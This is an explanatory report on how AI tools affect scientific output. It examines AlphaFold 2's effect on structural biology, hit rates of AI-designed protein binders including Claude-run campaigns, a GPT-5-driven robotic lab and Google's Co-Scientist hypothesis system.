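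The size of the advantage for non-native English speakers is less certain than its direction. If detectors flag their prose more often, the dating problem inflates their gain most. For example, if detectors flagged 25 percent of non-native speakers' papers and 10 percent of native speakers' papers, the false gains would be 33 and 11 percent. Easier writing also helps scientists most while they have unpublished results waiting. Lin and colleagues found that the vocabulary of abstracts became more complex, which could make research harder for the public to follow.

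## AlphaFold and the output of structural biologists

Google DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, and the first large set of its predictions in July 2021. Economists therefore know when scientists gained access to it, whereas they have to guess from an author's wording when she began using a chatbot. The release came more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, so they can now examine several years of later research.

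### What AlphaFold 2 supplies

Proteins carry out many of the tasks in a cell, such as speeding up chemical reactions and passing on signals. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does and where a drug could attach to it. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but for half a century they could not reliably work out the structure from that order.

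Before AlphaFold, structural biologists had to determine a protein's structure by experiment. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, a team purifies the protein, grows it into crystals, fires X-rays at them and calculates the structure from how the rays scatter. Mohnen and Gans (2026) estimate in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that one structure costs $100,000 to $300,000 and takes months to years. Many attempts fail. A large US programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 obtained structures for fewer than 3 percent of the proteins it selected. Since the 1970s, biologists worldwide have published about 130,000 distinct structures.

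AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably lie close together in the folded protein. The model learned to predict structures from such clues by training on about 170,000 structures determined by experiment. In a 2020 contest to predict structures that laboratories had determined but not yet released, it scored nearly 90 out of 100, roughly the accuracy of an experiment. Until 2016, winners of the contest had rarely scored above 40.

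Google DeepMind released 365,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021. A year later, it released more than 200 million, covering almost every known protein. Each structure has a confidence score for the position of every amino acid. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and David Baker won the other half for designing new proteins. The company has since broken up the AlphaFold team, but the database remains public, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*.

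### The release as a natural experiment

All biologists got the predictions at the same time, and few had expected them to be so accurate. But the predictions were more useful for proteins without a known structure than for those like haemoglobin, which already had good experimental structures. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared research on these two groups of proteins before and after the release. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins whose structures AlphaFold 2 predicts confidently with those whose structures it predicts poorly.

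Neither comparison depends on which scientists chose to use AlphaFold 2, so both avoid the selection bias that weakens most studies of AI users. But before the release, proteins with known structures had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as proteins without them, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates, which had been similar in the two groups from 2017 to 2020.

Yu, in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists with researchers in other life sciences. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, written for the Innovation Growth Lab, used data on 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. They compared work that builds on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biology and with work that builds on other recent advances in the field. They matched researchers with similar earlier careers, but the scientists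 still chose whether to build on AlphaFold 2.

### Experiments continued at the same rate

Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures submitted to the Protein Data Bank, the world's public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of submission did not fall after AlphaFold's release in 2021, and may have risen slightly. If predictions could replace experiments, it should have fallen. More than 60 percent of the structures submitted near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects.

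One reason structural biologists still do experiments is that a prediction usually shows a protein in its default shape, while biologists often want to know what shape it takes when a drug or another protein binds to it. Hill and Stein also cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experiments, in which roughly 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold 2 had placed very confidently were in the wrong position. Structural biologists may also keep doing experiments because that is what they were trained to do, but the leading journals still publish the results at the same rate, which suggests that other scientists value them.

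AlphaFold 2 did make part of the experimental work easier. To calculate a structure from X-ray data, biologists prefer to start from a model, usually the known structure of a similar protein. Those working on unusual proteins often had none and had to use slower methods, but they can now start from an AlphaFold prediction. Before AlphaFold 2 was released, biologists used a starting model about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a similar known structure than for other proteins. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points. When biologists used a starting model for a protein in this group and named the model, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

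This probably saved time, but the economists counted which methods were used and did not measure hours. Only 13 percent of the proteins in the sample lacked a similar known structure, which helps explain why total output hardly changed. Researchers also still had to grow crystals and collect data, and these steps remained bottlenecks because a prediction does not make a protein crystallize.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson report an apparently much larger effect. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent higher. But scientists who determine many structures have more reason to use AlphaFold 2. If the tool had raised its users' output by almost half, and many structural biologists used it, the total number of structures submitted should have risen noticeably unless other laboratories cut back.

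### Which structures laboratories determined

Mohnen and Gans followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025. For each, they calculated coverage, the share of amino acids that AlphaFold 2 places with reasonable confidence, which averages 87 percent. They estimated how the number of new experimental structures changed after the release for a fully covered protein, relative to one with no coverage.

| Type of experimental structure | Relative change for a fully covered protein |
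|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Further structures of proteins already in the archive | +64% |
| Further structures showing a new shape or a bound molecule | +98% |
| Further structures that only confirm a known one | +176% |
| First structure in a family of similar proteins | −49% |
| Structure with a fold not seen before | −62% |

The 41 percent is a difference between proteins and doesn't measure growth in the field. If laboratories switched from poorly predicted to well-predicted proteins, the difference would appear even if the total number of structures stayed the same. Few proteins have close to zero coverage, so comparing the best- and worst-covered quarters is more realistic. That difference is only 14 percent. The estimate also depends on adjustments for characteristics such as a protein's length and past popularity. In the unadjusted data, the number of structures rose most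 for proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts poorly. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to better electron microscopes, which made many of these large, difficult proteins easier to study.

They conclude that AlphaFold 2 led laboratories to study familiar proteins in more depth and explore less. First structures of individual proteins also became rarer where coverage was high, but part of that decline began before the release. The trend could affect later AI models, which learn from new experiments, by giving them fewer unfamiliar folds to train on. However, structures showing how a protein changes shape or binds a drug provide information that AlphaFold 2 lacks. Structures that only confirm known ones increased most, and their value to science is less clear. They may be useful checks on predictions or just easy repeats.

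By contrast, Jerry Qian's 2026 study found that structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts very well, especially those that few other researchers need, according to Hill and Stein's summary. Mohnen and Gans think this is compatible with their own results, because Qian found a fall in X-ray work on proteins with the highest confidence scores, while much of the increase they found came from electron microscopy. Hill and Stein found almost no change in the average confidence score of the proteins that laboratories chose. Laboratories may well have changed their choices, but the direction of the change seems to depend on the experimental method and on how researchers define a good prediction.

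Gabriel Cavalli studied how AlphaFold affected laboratories that were also trying to predict structures. According to Hill and Stein, the laboratories led by life scientists hired more computer scientists after Google DeepMind introduced the first version in 2018. The change in hiring does not show whether these laboratories discovered more.

### Papers on less-studied proteins

The clearest effect is on biologists who use structures but don't determine them. Hill and Stein counted papers on 546,646 proteins, using a database in which trained biologists link each protein to important publications about it. They left out papers that reported structures. After the release, research on proteins without an experimental structure grew by 16 to 25 percent relative to research on proteins that had one, and by 35 to 40 percent by 2024. This research covered what the proteins do, how they interact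 and how they contribute to disease.

This increase is relative to research on proteins that already had a structure, so total research could have grown or only shifted between proteins. By a rough calculation from Hill and Stein's figures, proteins without a structure accounted for about 44 percent of these papers before the release. The middle estimate, a relative rise of 22 percent, could mean that the total grew by about 10 percent while research on the other proteins stayed the same, or that the total did not grow and the share rose from 44 to 49 percent.

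Studies of individual scientists suggest that their total output grew little. Yu found that structural biologists published no more papers than before, although their new projects received 10 percent more citations. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson associate AlphaFold 2 with 2.5 percent more papers per researcher and 5.1 percent more per laboratory. These increases are similar to those associated with other major advances in the field.

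It is also uncertain how much of the shift AlphaFold 2 caused. In 2024 only about 2 percent of papers on proteins cited any of its three main publications. If it had increased the number of papers on unsolved proteins by a fifth, about one in six of those papers would not exist without it. Hill and Stein suspect that many users do not cite it. They also found that papers on unsolved proteins cited it about 50 percent more often than papers on solved ones, which supports their explanation but does not show how large the effect is.

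### Patents, clinical citations and drugs

A structure can help chemists find a molecule that fits a protein and blocks it. Hill and Stein therefore looked at published laboratory tests of whether candidate drugs bind to proteins, an early step in drug discovery. Tests on previously unsolved proteins rose by an estimated 2 percent relative to tests on solved ones. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 22 percent to a rise of about 34 percent, so the data can't rule out an effect as large as the one on basic research. The published data also leave out the many tests that drug companies keep secret.

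Many possible drug targets remain. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could target up to 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target about 15 percent. But before a company looks for a drug against a protein, it needs evidence that the protein contributes to a disease. That evidence comes from experiments on cells and animals, which biologists have only recently begun for many of these proteins.

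The Innovation Growth Lab's results are more favourable. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article, and patents were 22.6 to 34.2 percent more likely to cite papers and researchers that built on it. The patent figures were similar for other recent advances in structural biology. The clinical effect for papers was larger than for other AI methods of predicting proteins, but researchers who used AlphaFold 2 saw no increase in clinical citations of their work as a whole. They may simply have used it in the projects closest to medicine.

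It is too early to expect approved drugs based on AlphaFold's predictions. Biologists published the structure of an important HIV protein in 1989, and the first drug designed to block it reached patients in 1995, after regulators sped up their reviews because of the AIDS epidemic. Even at that unusual speed, a drug based on a prediction from July 2021 would not arrive until 2027.

### "A billion years of PhD time"

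Hassabis has compared AlphaFold's predictions to "a billion years of PhD time". The figure follows if each of the 200 million structures would take a doctoral student five years to determine. It is an estimate of the time needed to reproduce the database experimentally, not of the time scientists would otherwise have spent, because nobody would have paid for all those experiments. At $100,000 each, they would have cost $20 trillion.

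AlphaFold 2 could have saved much less time on existing work. Laboratories in Hill and Stein's sample submitted about 8,500 structures a year. If AlphaFold 2 had made all of those experiments unnecessary for five years, and each would have taken a student five years, it would have saved about 210,000 years of work, roughly one five-thousandth of a billion years. In fact, the experiments continued at the same rate.

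Most of AlphaFold's value must therefore come from new research that readily available predictions made possible. Hill described this effect of automation in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight*. But a prediction contributes little until somebody has a question about the protein. Hill and Stein's database favours proteins of particular scientific interest, yet it lists a paper from 2017 to 2024 other than a structure report for only 14 percent of the proteins they studied. The billion-year figure gives the other 86 percent the same weight.

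Even when a prediction is very useful, the time it saves is not the same as the time an experiment would have taken. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her team knew that a protein on the egg, Bouncer, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein that nobody had linked to reproduction, which helped the team propose that it joins two other sperm proteins to bind Bouncer. They still had to test the idea in the laboratory before publishing it in 2024. The billion-year comparison counts the prediction of Tmem81 as five years, the time a student would supposedly have needed to determine its structure. But without AlphaFold 2, no student would have had a reason to choose Tmem81 for studying fertilisation. The time saved depends on when somebody would have connected the protein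 with fertilisation in another way, which might have taken two years or twenty.

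## Design cycles in protein design laboratories

AlphaFold's predictions mostly describe proteins that already exist in nature. Other laboratories use related models to design new ones, usually binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target. Many drugs work by binding to a target. Binding is quick to measure, so a laboratory can report a hit rate, the share of tested candidates that meet a stated criterion, within weeks of finishing its designs. Researchers call one round of designing, making, testing and learning from a set of candidates a design cycle.

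### One cycle, step by step

The designer first uses biology to choose a target and where on its surface the binder should attach. Asimov Press' *How to Design Antibodies* uses the example of a protein on the surface of the Nipah virus, which kills 40 to 75 percent of the people it infects. The virus needs this protein to attach to human cells, so a binder might prevent infection if it covers the point of attachment but do nothing if it binds to the other side.

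Next, software produces thousands of candidates. RFdiffusion, which David Baker's group published in 2023, generates the path of the protein chain through space, and a second model chooses amino acids that should fold into that shape. BindCraft, from 2025, starts with a random sequence instead. AlphaFold 2 predicts how the protein would sit against the target, and BindCraft keeps changing the sequence to raise the prediction's confidence score.

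A filter then discards most of the candidates, usually keeping those that a structure-prediction model confidently predicts will bind in the intended position. *ProtDBench* (2026), a peer-reviewed comparison that used a large set of laboratory-tested designs, found that common models often disagreed about which candidates to keep, even under identical rules.

The remaining steps take place in a laboratory. Adaptyv Bio, a Swiss company that tests proteins for other groups, receives each design as a string of letters, translates it into DNA code and assembles the DNA. Robots add the DNA to a mixture of the machinery that cells use to build proteins, which makes the protein without living cells. An instrument then washes the target over the protein at several concentrations and records how quickly the target sticks and lets go. These rates are used to calculate the dissociation constant, the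 concentration of target at which half of the binders have bound a target molecule. A lower value means tighter binding, and drugs generally need a value of a few nanomolar or less. The designer can use the results to plan another round.

The table shows how long these stages take according to three companies: Adaptyv Bio, Chai Discovery, which develops design software, and Anthropic.

| Stage | Older methods | AI tools of 2025 and 2026 |
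|---|---|---|
| Choosing the site, generating and filtering designs | Weeks to months per target (Anthropic) | 1 day (Chai Discovery), 1 to 2 days (Anthropic) |
| Making the proteins and measuring binding | Weeks (Anthropic) | About 2 weeks (Chai Discovery, Adaptyv Bio) |
| Improving weak binders | Months (Chai Discovery) | Sometimes unnecessary |

The times for older methods are the companies' descriptions of typical projects. Nobody timed specialists using those methods on the same targets, so dividing one column by the other doesn't give a measured task speedup.

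### Hit rates since 2023

Before deep learning, designers docked small protein shapes onto the target and scored the fit with physics equations. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* puts the success rates of that period below 1 percent or even 0.01 percent, depending on the target. *Extracellular Peptide-Ligand Dimerization Actuator Receptor Design* gives a success rate of just under 20 percent for RFdiffusion. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo followed in 2024.

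According to the review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, BindCraft's developers reported in a peer-reviewed paper that between 10 and 100 percent of their designs worked, depending on the target. In *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*, outside researchers ran the software without adjusting it and found binders for one cancer protein and for one site on another protein, but none for the well-known cancer target PD-L1 or its partner. This was a harder test because they were designing peptides, which are shorter than the proteins BindCraft was built for.

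Antibodies are harder to design than small proteins because they bind with flexible loops. Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), a company report, describes using the model Chai-2 to design antibody fragments against 52 proteins with no known antibody structure. Of the 701 designs, 109 (16 percent) bound, and at least one design bound for half of the targets. The company says earlier methods rarely exceeded 0.1 percent. When Chai-2 was used to design small proteins for five targets, 68 percent of the designs bound, at least three times the best earlier rate for each target.

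Chai Discovery counted a design as a hit if its signal was more than three times the background and passed a small absolute threshold. This is a reasonable first screen, but *How validated are de novo binders really?*, a blog post by the software vendor Tamarind Bio, explains why such a hit may not be a confirmed binder. Some signals are ambiguous, and fitting an equation to them always produces an affinity value, whether or not the affinity is real. Chai also chose targets with a known natural partner, so each had at least one surface that another protein could bind.

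*BoltzGen*, a 2025 preprint, used a stricter criterion. Its developers and their partners tested at most 15 nanobodies (small, single-chain antibodies) against each of nine unfamiliar targets, and found nanomolar binders for 66 percent of the targets. They withheld some other results because partners wanted them kept confidential, so the published results may not be typical. In the Virtual Lab, another 2025 project, a team of LLM agents at Stanford altered existing nanobodies to fit newer coronavirus variants. Two of the team's 92 designs showed the most promising improvement in binding. That result isn't comparable with the other hit rates, because the starting nanobodies were already binders.

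*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), a company report from Anthropic, contains the largest set of fully reported results from 2026. Two Claude models received a 16,000-word guide to running a design campaign but no instructions about where to bind any target. Over 24 to 48 hours, they chose the binding sites, installed and ran public design software, and ranked 30 designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and tested 1,320 designs against 15 targets without knowing which model had produced them. Of these designs, 354 (27 percent) bound, and 14 of the targets had at least one binder.

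This is better evidence than most company reports offer, because Anthropic published every result, including the failures. The two laboratories' raw classifications agreed for 89 percent of the designs that both measured. Claude's ranking also helped, since 49 percent of its first choices bound, compared with 28 percent of all designs in the same campaigns. But specialised models generated the structures, and no human experts ran the same campaign with the same budget. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the result with a typical hit rate of 10 to 15 percent, but that rate comes from a public database covering other targets and older methods.

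The highest hit rates of 2026 are for familiar targets. In the preprint *ProteoCraft* (2026), 29 of 35 small proteins bound PD-L1, a target for which several earlier programs had designed binders. Another preprint, *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), reports a campaign against GM2A, a protein involved in an inherited disease. Nobody had reported a designed binder for GM2A before. The laboratory classified nine of 90 designs (10 percent) as binders, but the researchers counted only the six (6.7 percent) that bound at concentrations below one micromolar.

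| Designs | Publication | Targets | Hits counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BindCraft, small proteins | Peer-reviewed, 2025 | Various | Working designs | 10–100%, by target |
| Chai-2, antibody fragments | Company report, 2025 | 52 new | Signal over 3 times background | 16% of designs, 50% of targets |
| BoltzGen, nanobodies | Preprint, 2025 | 9 new | Nanomolar binding | 66% of targets |
| Claude, small proteins | Company report, 2026 | 15, mostly familiar | Combined judgment from two laboratories | 27% of designs, 93% of targets |
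| ProteoCraft, small proteins | Preprint, 2026 | PD-L1 | Binding in one assay | 83% of designs |
| GM2A designs | Preprint, 2026 | GM2A | Binding below one micromolar | 6.7% of designs |

### Competitions in one laboratory

Adaptyv Bio runs competitions in which anyone can submit designs, and its laboratory tests the entries in the same way. This removes the differences in assays and criteria that make published hit rates hard to compare.

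In Adaptyv Bio's second competition, 130 teams designed binders for EGFR, a protein that drives some cancers. They submitted 1,131 designs, and Adaptyv tested 400. Only two bound more tightly than cetuximab, an approved cancer drug, according to Cradle's *8x improvement in EGFR binding affinity*. Cradle won with a design that bound about eight times as tightly as an antibody fragment made from cetuximab. But Cradle started from an existing antibody, so its result shows that AI can improve a known binder, which is easier than designing one from scratch.

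In later competitions, hit rates depended heavily on the target. Among small proteins designed from scratch, 36 of 94 entries bound TREM2 (38 percent), 69 of 666 bound the Nipah protein (10 percent) and 9 of 245 bound RBX1 (4 percent). The entrants also changed between competitions, but this tenfold range is wider than most claimed differences between tools. A company can therefore double its hit rate by choosing easier targets.

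Claude's designs had hit rates of 80, 21 and 31 percent on these three targets, higher than those of the competition entries. Adaptyv Bio says Claude surpassed the hit rates of all Adaptyv's competitions, but Shanehsazzadeh claims a lead on only four of the six shared targets. The comparison also favours Claude, because its reading material included reports or results from four of the competitions, and the entrants ranged from experts to beginners.

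Affinity comparisons need similar caution because repeat measurements of the same protein can differ. Claude's best binder for RBX1 had a dissociation constant of 3.9 nanomolar. The winning competition entry originally measured 25.7 nanomolar, but 45 when the laboratory made it again and tested it alongside Claude's designs. Claude's binder was tighter by either measurement, but a difference of less than twofold between two binders could easily disappear in a repeat test.

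### How many candidates a laboratory needs

If each candidate has a chance *h* of working, it has a chance 1 − *h* of failing. If the candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of at least one hit, that probability must be no more than 0.05, which gives:

**n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − h)**

| Hit rate | Example | Candidates needed |
|---|---|---|
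| 0.1% | Earlier antibody design | 2,995 |
| 6.7% | GM2A | 44 |
| 16% | Chai-2 antibodies | 18 |
| 27% | Claude's designs | 10 |
| 46% | Within BindCraft's range | 5 |

Making and measuring 3,000 proteins one at a time is laborious, so laboratories usually test that many as a mixture, for example by having yeast cells display them and collecting the cells that bind the target. They then have to identify the hits and test them again individually. A laboratory with only 18 candidates can fit them on one small plate and skip the large screen.

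In practice, some targets are much harder than others, so hits are not independent. Chai Discovery tested an average of about 13 antibodies per target. At a hit rate of 16 percent, roughly 90 percent of the targets would have had at least one hit if hits were independent, but only 50 percent did. Claude had no hits among 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface offers little to grip. More candidates of the same kind would probably not have helped much. Hit rates averaged over many targets therefore make success on a new target look more certain than it is.

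With hard targets, it can also be difficult to tell bad luck from a bad method. An earlier campaign against GM2A tested 30 designs and found no binders. If its true hit rate had been 6.7 percent, as in the later campaign, it would have had a 12 percent chance of finding none.

A high hit rate can also reduce the number of rounds a project needs. Older designs often bound weakly, and laboratories spent further rounds mutating and retesting them. If the first plate contains a nanomolar binder, the project may not need those rounds. But each round still takes about as long, because the laboratory has to assemble DNA, produce protein and measure binding whether 1 percent or 80 percent of the designs work.

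Suppose a laboratory used to spend four weeks on design and two weeks on testing in each round, and needed three rounds, for a total of 126 days. If AI cuts design to two days per round and the first round succeeds, the project takes 16 days, which is almost 8 times as fast. If the laboratory still needs three rounds, the project takes 48 days, which is 2.6 times as fast. Testing takes up 42 of those 48 days, so an even faster design program could save at most six more days.

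Some groups still run large screens. In March 2026 Manifold Bio announced that it had tested a million designs from an NVIDIA model against 127 targets in one experiment, or almost 8,000 designs per target. Such experiments help researchers compare design methods and find which unintended proteins a binder sticks to.

### Attempts to shorten the round

Laboratory work now takes up most of a round, so several groups have tried to automate it. In the best-known attempt, OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The two companies looked for a cheaper way to make an existing protein in a cell-free mixture, rather than designing new proteins. Adaptyv Bio uses the same cell-free method to produce designs for testing.

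In the preprint *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a system in which GPT-5 proposed recipes for making a green fluorescent protein, varying the amounts of salts, sugars and other ingredients. Software checked that robots could carry out the recipes. The robots then mixed the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. In six rounds over six months, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27 percent more protein per litre.

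That reduction cannot all be attributed to GPT-5. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, after staff had changed the DNA and the preparation of the cell extract. At the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes. The experiment also did not compare GPT-5 with a simpler search program, and it took the cost of the old recipe from the earlier paper instead of testing the recipe again in the same laboratory.

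It is also unclear how much GPT-5 lowered the cost. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90 percent of the old recipe's cost. Ginkgo's staff had written a protocol in which the robots added fixed amounts of both to every reaction, and these amounts were smaller than in the old recipe. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,280, and more than four fifths of that saving came from using less extract and DNA. GPT-5 probably contributed more to the higher yield, by finding cheap ingredients that worked well together.

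Automation greatly increased the number of experiments in a round, but the last three rounds still took two months, or about three weeks each. A reaction takes less than a day. The rounds took longer partly because each filled between 48 and 128 plates. People also still had to prepare and load materials, and plates sometimes waited longer when the laboratory was busy.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result concerns one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, it produced only six in amounts large enough to detect with a standard test. Cheaper production could let protein designers test more candidates for the same money, but it would not shorten the wait for results.

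Another way to shorten a round is to work with simpler molecules. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes agents that design aptamers, short pieces of DNA that fold up and bind a target. The laboratory can test the DNA directly, without producing a protein from it. For one target, the blood-clotting protein thrombin, the hit rate rose from 0 to 26 to 42 percent over three rounds. The first round failed because other parts of the DNA stuck to the section meant for binding, so much of the first increase came from correcting that mistake. Still, the agents learned something new from the laboratory data. Most of the protein campaigns with high hit rates, including those with Claude and Chai-2, tested only one round, so they cannot show how well AI learns from its failures.

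Some of the delay comes from waiting for data to be analyzed and reported. In a separate test, Anthropic gave Claude the raw data from two routine measurements of a chemical compound, and it returned the analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. The contract laboratory's staff needed about two minutes of hands-on work to process one of these measurements, but their finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. An AI that is always available could remove such waits even if it works no faster than a chemist.

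### From a binder to a medicine

A protein that binds its target has completed only the first stage of drug development. According to Adaptyv Bio, a company must next find out whether it can manufacture the protein in a suitable form, whether the protein has the intended effect in living cells, and whether it works in more realistic tissue models. Tests of safety and benefit in animals and people follow.

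A candidate that binds the wrong proteins can be ruled out early. NVIDIA reports designs that bound the intended target for 115 of its 127 targets, but it found designs that bound something else for all 127. Manifold Bio, which ran the experiment, counted specific binders for only 68 percent of the targets. Many hit rates come from tests against the intended target alone, which would not detect off-target binding.

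Fewer groups have shown that their designs do anything useful in cells. NVIDIA reports binders that block a signal involved in muscle wasting. In *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors*, researchers designed binders for a protein on blood-cancer cells and studied which ones worked as parts of receptors for immune cells. The tightest binder is not necessarily the best, because the receptor also has to make the immune cell attack the cancer.

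Features that help a protein stick to its target may also make it stick to copies of itself, which makes it harder to manufacture and store. Chai Discovery screened its antibodies for some unwanted binding, but says further tests must establish whether they stay stable when heated, clump, form solutions too thick to inject or provoke an immune reaction. In Anthropic's study, 130 of the 233 binders tested against the mouse version of their target also bound that version. The other 103 would be hard to study in ordinary mice, so a laboratory might need a substitute molecule or genetically altered animals.

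Several antibodies that companies describe as AI-designed have reached patients. Biolojic Design (2026) says the first was imneskibart, which came from its design platform. Imneskibart entered its first trial in 2022 and is now in phase 2, when researchers usually look for signs of benefit. In November 2026 US regulators cleared another of the company's antibodies, BD200, for a first trial in cancer patients. BigHat Biosciences and Earendil Labs (2026) announced that they had given antibodies to the first participants in their phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety and dose. These are all company announcements, and none of the four antibodies has regulatory approval.

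They also provide little evidence about the newest design tools. Biolojic modifies human antibodies rather than designing binders from scratch. Chai-2's results date only from June 2025, when its developers were still checking basic drug properties.

It is also unclear whether AI brought these antibodies to patients any sooner. Earendil Labs praises its own speed without saying how long the work took. AbTherx (2026), which finds antibodies by immunising mice that carry human antibody genes, says an antibody from its mice entered phase 1 less than three years after the company was founded. An AI company would therefore need to reach the clinic in well under three years for its speed to be clear evidence of an advantage, and even then an easier target could explain the difference.

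The developers' claims concern a much shorter part of the process. Anthropic says its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up aspects of drug design about tenfold. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* added that, for three targets, a newer model had designed binders with ten times the affinity of the best competition entries. Both claims may be correct, but if design takes three months of a 12-year path to approval, a tenfold speedup saves less than three months, about 2 percent of the total.

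The saving could be larger if better designs removed months of later optimisation or made previously impossible targets accessible. Tighter binding can also allow lower doses and reduce side effects. But tighter binding cannot make a drug work if its target protein turns out not to cause the disease, and Anthropic itself says that many of the obstacles to faster drug development come from policy and operations.

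## AI co-scientist systems and their laboratory tests

Several groups have built AI co-scientists to produce hypotheses about what causes a disease, which protein designers need to choose a good target. On 19 May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two of these systems, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the research non-profit FutureHouse. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both teams want their systems to work with scientists rather than replace them.

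### How Co-Scientist generates and ranks hypotheses

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system in which a scientist enters a research goal, such as finding existing drugs that might work against leukaemia, and can add her own ideas. A supervisor agent divides the goal into tasks for six other agents, all based on Google's Gemini models. The paper groups the six agents' work into three phases.

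In the first phase, a generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, and a proximity agent groups similar ones to keep the search broad. In the second, a reflection agent criticises each hypothesis as a peer reviewer would, and a ranking agent runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate. In the third, an evolution agent improves and combines the winners, which then compete again. A meta-review agent collects lessons from the debates and writes the final proposal. The system uses most of its computing time to check hypotheses against papers and databases.

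The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. A hypothesis gains points when it wins a comparison and loses points when it is beaten. In the standard version, the gap between two ratings gives the expected result:

**chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))**

A hypothesis rated 100 points above another should win 64 percent of the time. Co-Scientist uses an LLM, Gemini, to pick the winner, whereas in chess the rules determine who has won. A high rating therefore means that Gemini tended to pick the hypothesis over others, which may or may not mean that it is true.

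*Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) offers some evidence that Co-Scientist's ratings reflect the quality of its output. When Co-Scientist answered questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, answers with higher ratings were more often correct. Seven experts also supplied 15 research problems with their own best guesses at solutions. Given enough computing time, Co-Scientist's hypotheses received higher ratings than the experts' guesses, but this is weak evidence because the ratings came from Co-Scientist itself. In a separate comparison on 11 problems, experts preferred its hypotheses to those of other AI models. However, GPQA questions have known answers, and the experts' preferences don't show whether the hypotheses would hold up when tested.

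### Drugs for leukaemia and liver fibrosis

Google and its partners tested some of the hypotheses in the laboratory. For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, Co-Scientist looked for drugs that doctors already use for other purposes. It wrote proposals in the style of applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and Google Cloud (2026) says expert oncologists reviewed them and chose which to test.

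The selected drugs inhibited several lines of leukaemia cells at doses that Gottweis and Natarajan call clinically relevant. Three of the drugs, including KIRA6, were new suggestions for this cancer. So Co-Scientist can suggest drugs that oncologists consider worth testing and that work on cells in a dish. But Google's announcement doesn't say how many drugs Co-Scientist proposed, so readers can't calculate a hit rate. The oncologists may also deserve much of the credit for avoiding bad candidates. To measure what Co-Scientist added, a second group of oncologists would have to pick drugs without it, and a laboratory would have to test both lists without knowing which was which.

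The second test concerned liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver. Co-Scientist identified three epigenetic modifiers, proteins that influence which genes a cell uses, as possible targets and suggested existing drugs that act on them. Researchers at Stanford University tested the drugs on organoids, small lab-grown clumps of human liver tissue. Google's chart compares the treated organoids with some that received only a substance that causes fibrosis and others that received that substance and a known inhibitor. All the suggested drugs had a statistically significant effect (p < 0.01).

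Organoids resemble a liver more closely than a single layer of cells does, and the known inhibitor confirmed that the test could detect a working drug. The chart supports the claim that these drugs counteract fibrosis in organoids, but it can't show whether a liver specialist would have chosen worse targets or taken longer to find them.

### A mechanism that a London group had already found

The third test is the best known, and it involved no new experiments. Researchers at Imperial College London had been studying pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which move between bacteria inside virus-like shells and can help spread resistance to antibiotics. They wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs got into many different species. Their experiments had shown that a cf-PICI can attach its shell to the tails of different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Since a phage's tail helps determine which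 bacteria it can enter, attaching to several kinds of tail lets the DNA enter more species.

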